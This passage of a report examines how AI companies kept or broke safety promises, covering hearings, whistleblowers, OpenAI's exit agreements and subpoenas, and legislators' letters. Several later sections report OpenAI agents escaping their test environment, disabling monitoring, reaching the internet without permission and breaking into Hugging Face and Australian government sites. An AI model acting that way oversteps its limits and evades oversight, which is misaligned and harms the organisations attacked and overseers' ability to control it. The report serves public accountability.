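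When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she gave two examples. She said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate on safety. Her other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event amid internal concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments.

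Toner presented both the rushed GPT-4o tests and the GPT-4 episode as matters of public reporting, and she told Hawley that her confidentiality obligations limited what more she could say. She had left the board before GPT-4o launched, so her testimony adds little independent evidence to the Post's article on the tests. The GPT-4 episode came before the White House commitments, and the lapse she described in it was Microsoft's.

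Hawley read Toner an assurance Altman had earlier given the subcommittee, that OpenAI conducts extensive testing, brings in outside experts and builds in safety monitoring before it releases a new system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could be accurately described that way, but that the real question was how much is enough and who decides. A company could involve its safety team when it first conceives a product, or hand the team a finished product a couple of weeks before launch, and keep the same promise either way. If a former director who distrusted the company's leadership would not call the assurance false, an outsider would struggle to prove that it was.

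Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, described the incentives at Google, where she started the "Ethical AI" team. She said staff earned promotions and raises for launching things, and nobody was promoted for preventing bad headlines. She and her colleagues therefore designed model cards as something staff could launch. In 2025, Google was late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mitchell also doubted Google's public claim that its PaLM model had learned to translate Bengali without seeing paired Bengali and English sentences, because she thought developers generally lack a rigorous understanding of their training data. She did not claim to know what PaLM's data contained.

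David Evan Harris worked on Facebook and Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams from 2018 to 2023, and he said that neither team still existed. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (Harris, 2024), he called voluntary self-regulation "a myth". His main example was Facebook, which chose in 2018 to show fewer viral videos. TikTok took advantage, and by 2024 Facebook was promoting similar videos to win back its audience. Harris also warned that lobbyists get "shall" changed to "may" in draft laws. xAI's safety framework has the same weakness, since it lists thresholds that the company "may utilize".

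His evidence that AI companies in particular had failed to keep their promises was weaker. He told the hearing that there had been very little clear progress on the White House commitments, but he had left Meta in 2023 and was judging most of that progress as an outsider.

### What happened to the requests

The witnesses agreed on several requests. The table lists those that bear most on safety commitments and what happened afterwards.

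| Request | Who made it | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger protection for whistleblowers | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 |
| Independent testing or audits | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 to require federal evaluation of advanced AI systems |
| Mandatory disclosure about testing and risk | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | SB 53 requires some of this from the largest developers in California |
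| Federal reporting rules written into statute | Toner | The proposed rules relied on a Biden executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025 |
| Clear liability for harm caused by AI | Toner, Harris | Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill in September 2025 |

The hearing probably deserves limited credit for the federal bills. Blumenthal and Hawley had published a framework with licensing, independent oversight and liability a year earlier, and the witnesses were largely endorsing existing proposals. Blumenthal said at the hearing that he hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly". Two years later, an Associated Press report published by KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), still described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

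Toner's request for a statute looks prudent in hindsight, since a new president could cancel the executive order but not a law. She had also asked for disclosure about internal deployments and real-world incidents. OpenAI's 2026 reports on agents that escaped their test environment or disabled monitoring concern these subjects.

The hearing put less pressure on the companies than the senators' July letter had. No company had a representative on the panel, and no one had a deadline to answer the witnesses' claims. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

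### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

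Coxon had less financial motive than most insiders. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months with no stock, because it vests only after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. His short time there also limits what he could have seen. In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

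His account therefore contains no allegation that Anthropic broke a particular commitment. He did report colleagues' private remarks, including their description of the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, largely agreed with him in public. In International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said that current models pose no such threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

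In 2024, OpenAI's leaders had thanked Leike and promised to do more. Hubinger conceded much of Coxon's warning, which left critics little to expose. Anthropic could admit that it had no solution to the larger problem without admitting that it had broken a promise.

Days after Coxon's posts, which drew more than 125 million views, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face had happened two months earlier, and Coxon himself had called it a warning shot that might make the companies more willing to coordinate. His resignation may therefore have influenced the timing of their statements more than their views.

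### The New York City Council hearing

Coxon testified on 5 October 2026 before the full New York City Council, alongside Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. The Council also called the companies and, unlike the senators in their 2024 letter, used its subpoena power. Meta agreed to appear, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so only after the Council threatened them with subpoenas, Speaker Julie Menin said in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI sent nobody even after a subpoena.

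The insiders' most widely reported testimony was more about the industry's direction than any single broken promise. Coxon said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Turner warned that the companies might be building an adversary in misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo called for more transparency and slower development of the leading models.

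*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Menin had announced the hearing by saying that whistleblowers "are why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI". That gives them too much credit, because Toner's written testimony in 2024 had already quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent.

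The companies' representatives testified under oath, which made the session a stronger form of answerability. Menin asked each to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none did. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. This is a demanding standard, but she did not say who would judge whether OpenAI had met it.

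The Council was considering ten bills by then, according to CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony*. One would create a right to sue AI companies directly, and another would require that a human operator be able to shut their systems down. The Council was also considering third-party approval for AI systems used in the city and a programme to give whistleblowers a share of the fines from companies that break the law. Councillors had proposed these measures before the insiders testified, so the testimony can at most have helped to pass or amend them. Whistleblowers would be rewarded only if a company had broken the law, so an employee who revealed only a broken voluntary promise would get nothing.

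## Legal and contractual pressure on critics and former staff

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers put anyone who left and then criticised the company, as Leike and Kokotajlo did, at risk of losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI later withdrew the terms, but legal pressure on critics took other forms, including subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested on a schedule. Start-up employees usually think of vested equity as like salary they have already been paid. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell their stakes.

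Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May 2024 and published many of the documents five days later. The termination letter required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days to keep their vested units, which meant giving up the right to sue over past disputes. The documents also included a non-disparagement clause that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives" (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024). Even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

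A contract normally requires each side to give something, but OpenAI offered people equity they had already earned in exchange for lifelong silence. The secrecy clause barred them from telling outsiders about the agreement.

Vox found that OpenAI pressed people to sign quickly. In two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another two weeks, a company representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book". Another employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be excluded from future tender offers, which meant he might never be able to sell it.

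Kokotajlo refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

### Altman's apology and the release of former staff

On 18 May Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he conceded that the exit papers should not have included a provision about cancelling equity. He added that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

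The documents made this explanation harder to accept. Kwon had signed a termination letter that contained the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity, which gave the company broad power to cancel former employees' stakes or stop them from selling. Gizmodo took the signatures to mean that Altman did know. They show that he was responsible for the terms, but they are weaker evidence of what he knew, since chief executives sign long legal documents they may not have read closely.

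In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" (Fortune, 2025). Markov filed the declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, along with a brief from twelve former employees. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

On 23 May 2024, six days after Vox's first article, OpenAI wrote to former staff. It told them that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. It also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. No authority had ordered OpenAI to do any of this. The news had caused an uproar among its employees, who held equity under the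 same terms, and this probably influenced the company more than outside criticism did.

OpenAI made an exception for mutual agreements when it released former staff from non-disparagement clauses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, so some were still bound. Mutual clauses seem most likely in individually negotiated departures, which would tend to involve senior people, who know the most. Kwon repeated the exception when he answered the five senators that summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*.

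OpenAI was also vaguer about tender offers than about cancelling equity. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. Piper pointed out that the company had not committed to letting critics sell.

### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a complaint they had filed with the agency. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive because the agreements could penalise staff who took concerns to federal regulators. The Washington Post reported the complaint on 13 July.

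Unlike the dispute over equity, the complaint invoked a legal rule. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting the agency about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employer can therefore break the rule without punishing anyone. The rule covers only securities law, though, so an employee who believed that a model was dangerous would have to connect the danger to something like a misleading statement to investors.

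OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Post that the company had already made "important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". Those changes did not settle the complaint, because it was also about confidentiality. Someone free to criticise a company in general terms may still be forbidden to show a regulator evidence.

The senators had asked OpenAI to stop enforcing the old terms, but Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said this would not be enough to undo the fear the agreements had created, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). The outlet sells Kohn's book, so it is not a neutral source. But OpenAI's letter of 23 May did leave the problem he described, since former staff who had kept quiet for years because of a contract now had to trust the company that had written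 it.

No outcome of the complaint appears to have become public.

### Senator Grassley's questions

Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for over a decade. His staff asked OpenAI's staff for records on 19 July and again on 29 July 2024. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote directly to Altman and set a deadline of 15 August.

Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements, and requested copies of the new versions. He also asked how many employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023 and whether OpenAI had allowed each request, and he sought the related records. This suggests he thought staff had to ask permission, which is the sort of barrier the SEC's rule is meant to prevent. He also asked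 how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and on what grounds.

In his letter to the other senators, Kwon partly answered the first question by writing that OpenAI would not enforce most non-disparagement agreements. But a promise not to enforce a clause is weaker than a new contract without it, and Grassley had asked to see the contracts. Any reply OpenAI sent him does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether he received any of the records. As the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, he could not issue a subpoena on his own.

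### Subpoenas to nonprofits

Parties to a US lawsuit can subpoena documents from people outside the case. In 2025, while fighting Musk's suit over its plan to restructure, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to a summary of press coverage by Particle News. Six had no part in the suit, and the seventh had only filed a supporting brief.

One target was Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation and had criticised the restructuring. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy came to his door as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California transparency bill that Encode supported. Calvin kept quiet until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed the bill, to avoid distracting from it. He then accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reprints his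 post.

The Midas Project received a nearly identical subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others. Subpoenas that reporters reviewed also sought donor information and every message that mentioned Musk, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg.

Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had sided with Musk early on, that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only submitted comments on harmonising the bill with other standards, as The Decoder reported.

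Musk was a competitor as well as an opponent in court, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether he was paying for campaigns against it. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state transparency bill to defend itself against Musk. The suspicion of Musk funding also fits The Midas Project poorly, since the group had publicly accused Musk's AI company of missing its safety deadline. Johnston and Encode both denied taking money from Musk, and Johnston said he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked.

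In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an October 2025 article from The Verge, law professor James Grimmelmann said that the subpoenaed nonprofits would face large legal bills whether they complied or resisted in court. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Johnston said his lawyers had told him that the demands were unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. He also said that insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of news reports about the subpoena. Some OpenAI employees publicly criticised the use of subpoenas.

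In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from demanding more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, and ruled that questions about any role for Meta and Zuckerberg would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling weakened the case for asking nonprofits about Meta, but it did not decide whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper. OpenAI had won the Musk case at trial by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that victory does not show that the nonprofits had been working with him.

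### Dismissals, and conduct at other companies

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not say publicly what the information was or who had received it.

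KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of the three fired employees had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual". He also feared that OpenAI would use his firing as an excuse to stop working with METR, a nonprofit that had examined its internal records of the attack. OpenAI denied punishing the three for speaking out and said it remained committed to outside evaluators.

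Outsiders cannot check either account while the information stays secret. An AI company has legitimate secrets, and a researcher who leaks them is not protected merely by working on safety. But OpenAI also decides which of its information counts as sensitive. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is a partial exception, though METR could write it only because OpenAI had given it access.

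Google had a similar dispute before any of the safety pledges existed. Margaret Mitchell had publicly criticized how the company treated her colleague Timnit Gebru. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents out of its systems. She later testified to the Senate about the company's incentives.

Anthropic used non-disparagement terms too, but did not tie them to equity. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. The previous month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, in which they complained about broad confidentiality agreements in general.

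The closest comparison to OpenAI's subpoenas is the lawsuits that X, Musk's social media company, has filed against nonprofits that criticised it. Grimmelmann also compared the two. A lawsuit puts far more pressure on a small organisation than a demand for documents does. However, OpenAI is the only AI company known to have made vested equity depend on silence.

### What the law protects

SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers in California since January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop covered employees from reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not qualify. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines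 as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also protects employees who report breaches of the law itself, which requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. An employee who reports that a company has ignored its own framework may therefore have protection that did not exist in 2024.

Sayidali and colleagues consider the level of danger required for whistleblower protection under SB 53 too high. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, for example, so to be protected, an employee who had seen it coming would have needed to argue that something far worse was likely or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53. Federal law currently offers private-sector staff little more protection.

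The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe what they report, and give them six years to bring a claim, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, but it offers whistleblowers no financial reward.

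The bill has bipartisan support but has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley's bill was still pending in November and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but their plans for AI were still unclear on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

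The table sets the three measures against the practices described above.

| Practice | SEC rule | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening vested equity to prevent public criticism | No | No | Probably not |
| Contracts that deter reports to regulators | Yes, if the report concerns securities law | Yes, for eligible staff reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53 | Yes, including for former staff |
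| Firing staff for sharing information with outside evaluators | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Subpoenas to nonprofits | No | No | No |

All three measures protect people who go to the authorities, and the two AI measures also cover reports inside the company. They don't clearly cover Kokotajlo, who wanted to speak to the public, or the three researchers, whom OpenAI accused of sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI's retreat on equity in May 2024 therefore still depends largely on the company keeping its word.

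Whistleblower law does not protect Encode or The Midas Project, because neither was ever an OpenAI employee. A nonprofit in their position can ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena, but it usually has to pay a lawyer to do so.

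## Letters and inquiries from legislators

Most of the legislators who have questioned AI companies about their safety promises had less power to demand information than OpenAI had as a party to a lawsuit, which allowed it to demand private messages from nonprofits. A member of Congress can write to a company and set a deadline, but the company can legally ignore the letter. Forcing an answer normally takes a subpoena from a committee or subcommittee, and the majority party usually controls whether to issue one. Someone who defies a subpoena can face prosecution for contempt of Congress.

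A letter can still be useful. If the company replies, anyone can later compare its actions with a dated, written position from a named executive. If it doesn't reply, the published questions show what it left unanswered, and it takes some political risk, since the same legislators may later vote on laws that govern it.

### The 2024 letter to OpenAI

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, all Democrats, and Angus King, an independent, wrote to OpenAI on 22 July 2024. Warner chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee at the time, but the five wrote as individual senators and not for a committee.

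Press reports prompted the letter, but some of its questions went beyond those reports. In the copy from Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers. They asked what misuse the company had seen after releasing its latest models, and how large a problem would have to be before its monitoring was very likely to catch it. They also asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next foundation model (a general-purpose model on which a company builds its products) before release.

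Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. He said the company would keep its 20 percent pledge, according to Bloomberg. Like Altman, he described the pledge as covering safety work across the company.

OpenAI's original announcement partly supports Kwon, because the company said it expected many teams to contribute. But it reserved the compute specifically for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, whereas Kwon's "safety" could include ordinary work on current products.

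The wording of the senators' question also let Kwon say yes without agreeing to what they had described. They asked whether OpenAI would dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to safety. The pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the total as OpenAI adds chips. Kwon kept to the narrower promise, writing of "the computing resources we had secured". The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so he did not have to give one.

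Kwon kept the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements. According to the Press Herald (2024), a spokesperson answering Senator Grassley's separate letter mentioned no exception and said the company had voided the terms for "all current and former employees". The five senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics from selling their equity in tender offers. Kwon answered that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which is a separate issue from whether critics could sell it.

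Altman addressed the question about government testing in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluates models, early access to its next foundation model. The institute announced an agreement at the end of August. This answer was the easiest to check because the institute also had to sign the agreement.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

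The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro reached legislators more slowly. When Google released the model without a model card in March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That claim made it hard to argue that the White House reporting pledge didn't cover the model, and Fortune (2025) concluded that it almost certainly did.

Google defended the release as "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases were limited and that a model card would follow when the model went into production. But Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days earlier, TIME reported, and had said it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

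Google's model card of 16 April had only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, nearly five weeks after the release, Google added a 17-page document with specific evaluations. The document reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the technical reports Google published through June either.

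On 2 July a member of the UK parliament asked the technology secretary what assessment he had made of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. British ministers are expected to answer such questions, so legislators reliably get a reply, but from the government and not the company. Feryal Clark (2025) replied for the department five days later in a written answer headed *Google*. She said the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers about their frameworks. She also welcomed a framework that Google had recently published.

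Clark did not assess Google's compliance. She also did not say whether or when AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the government was well placed to do so because the institute is part of her department.

The letter from parliamentarians appeared on 29 August. PauseAI's UK branch organised it, and 60 members of both houses and several parties signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists what they wanted from the company:

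- a definition of deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- a fixed timetable for publishing safety reports on future models
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of their tests

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group chose Google because the London headquarters of its AI division made it an easy target, and that he was worried about other companies too. At the time, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card.

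Google denied any breach. It said its models went through rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. Readers of its denial could easily assume that AISI had checked the model beforehand. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but TIME's article does not make clear when they had access.

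Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause. The signatories promised to "publicly report" what their models can do, but the text sets no date, so a report published 22 days late still meets the literal wording. The critics' reading, that the report was due at release, is more natural, because a safety report is much less useful once hundreds of millions of people have the model, and Google could have written a grace period into the promise. Google seems to have violated the intent of the commitment more than its wording.

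The critics' case is weaker on the testing clause. Google says it assessed the risks internally before release, and the wording on outside evaluations leaves companies wide discretion. The text mentions a company's home government as one possible evaluator, but Google's home government is American, so Google had not specifically promised to give AISI early access. Still, withholding the model from AISI until after release defeated much of the purpose of an institute that can look for dangers before the public is exposed to them.

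Google is most open to criticism over its promise to explain outsiders' part in testing. It named no testers until TIME's article in late August, more than four months after Fortune had asked directly about AISI. This promise has no deadline either, but it is hard to see how such a long silence is consistent with it. The legislators did get the explanation their letter requested, partly through TIME's reporting. Google's published statements did not address any of the letter's three requests about future models.

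### The Hugging Face letters

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress from both parties sent the company questions. On 10 August, a group of members led by Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote a letter in which they asked about possible negligence and called for hearings and federal rules (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

OpenAI answered on 31 August. Two days later Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and set a new deadline of 15 September. He said OpenAI had mostly pointed to material that was already public, including a conference talk, a blog post and outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk. It had not released the logs he wanted. Casar is a critic of the company, but his letter links to OpenAI's reply, so readers can check his account against it.

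Casar listed nine matters that he considered unanswered. One was how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, who had decided, and whether the safeguards it required were in place before the test began. Another was how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. Casar wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote to its reply, but had not described or counted it.

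Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI seven questions on 9 September, with answers due on the 24th. He asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment, and an explanation of why it had released its new GPT-6 Astra model after acknowledging that the model was harder to monitor. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. In his 2024 reply to the five senators, Kwon had cited the newly created committee as evidence that OpenAI took safety seriously.

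The letters differ on how much METR and Redwood could see. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had given them data covering a single week. Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access to records covering 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal's "week" may refer to the time they had to look at the records. Either way, OpenAI decided what its investigators could examine.

Senator Josh Hawley also wrote on 9 September, with more authority than the others because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He demanded answers to 16 questions and records of OpenAI's policies and its handling of rogue AI activity, all by 1 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also wanted internal communications about decisions by OpenAI's leaders (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

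Hawley accused OpenAI of being "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour, and said it had "redacted many important details" of the incident, Deccan Chronicle reported. OpenAI's own report partly supports the first charge. Stanciuc points out that, according to the report, an internal team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet without permission in late May, and cybersecurity tests resumed in July. OpenAI says it did not understand the implications in May. Whether resuming was reckless depends on what its staff knew between May and July, which the internal communications Hawley requested might show.

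The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes OpenAI's single statement in response to both senators, in which spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Hawley had already complained that the report left things out.

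No fuller reply to Hawley appears to be public, and no committee is known to have subpoenaed OpenAI over the attack. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered Blumenthal's seven questions.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline for OpenAI's answers. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked the government and the companies to tell the public more about incidents and how well safeguards work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Hawley used the hearing to promote a bill that would make companies liable for designing AI agents recklessly, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* noted that it was unclear when he would introduce it.

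Other officials used powers that the letter writers lacked. On 1 October, the day replies to Hawley were due, California's attorney general announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. About two weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

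### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

Australian legislators got more from OpenAI by questioning an executive in person. In late September 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that the company's agents had broken into several government websites in June, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. On 6 October, Kwon testified in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI.

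Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An Australian committee has few practical ways to compel a chief executive who lives abroad to appear.

Kwon began by apologising, saying that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August but did not notify the government until 10 September. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned it was better to share partial information.

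The committee could also press Kwon on points he had not volunteered, which a company can leave out of a reply to a letter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent an email about it.

He also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, keep them updated, and review its agents' testing back to November 2025. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which the government was considering. Until such a law passes, the promise to notify people quickly is another voluntary commitment.

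On 23 November, the minister responsible for Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline in which OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The timeline fits the dates Kwon gave and puts the delay at about four weeks.

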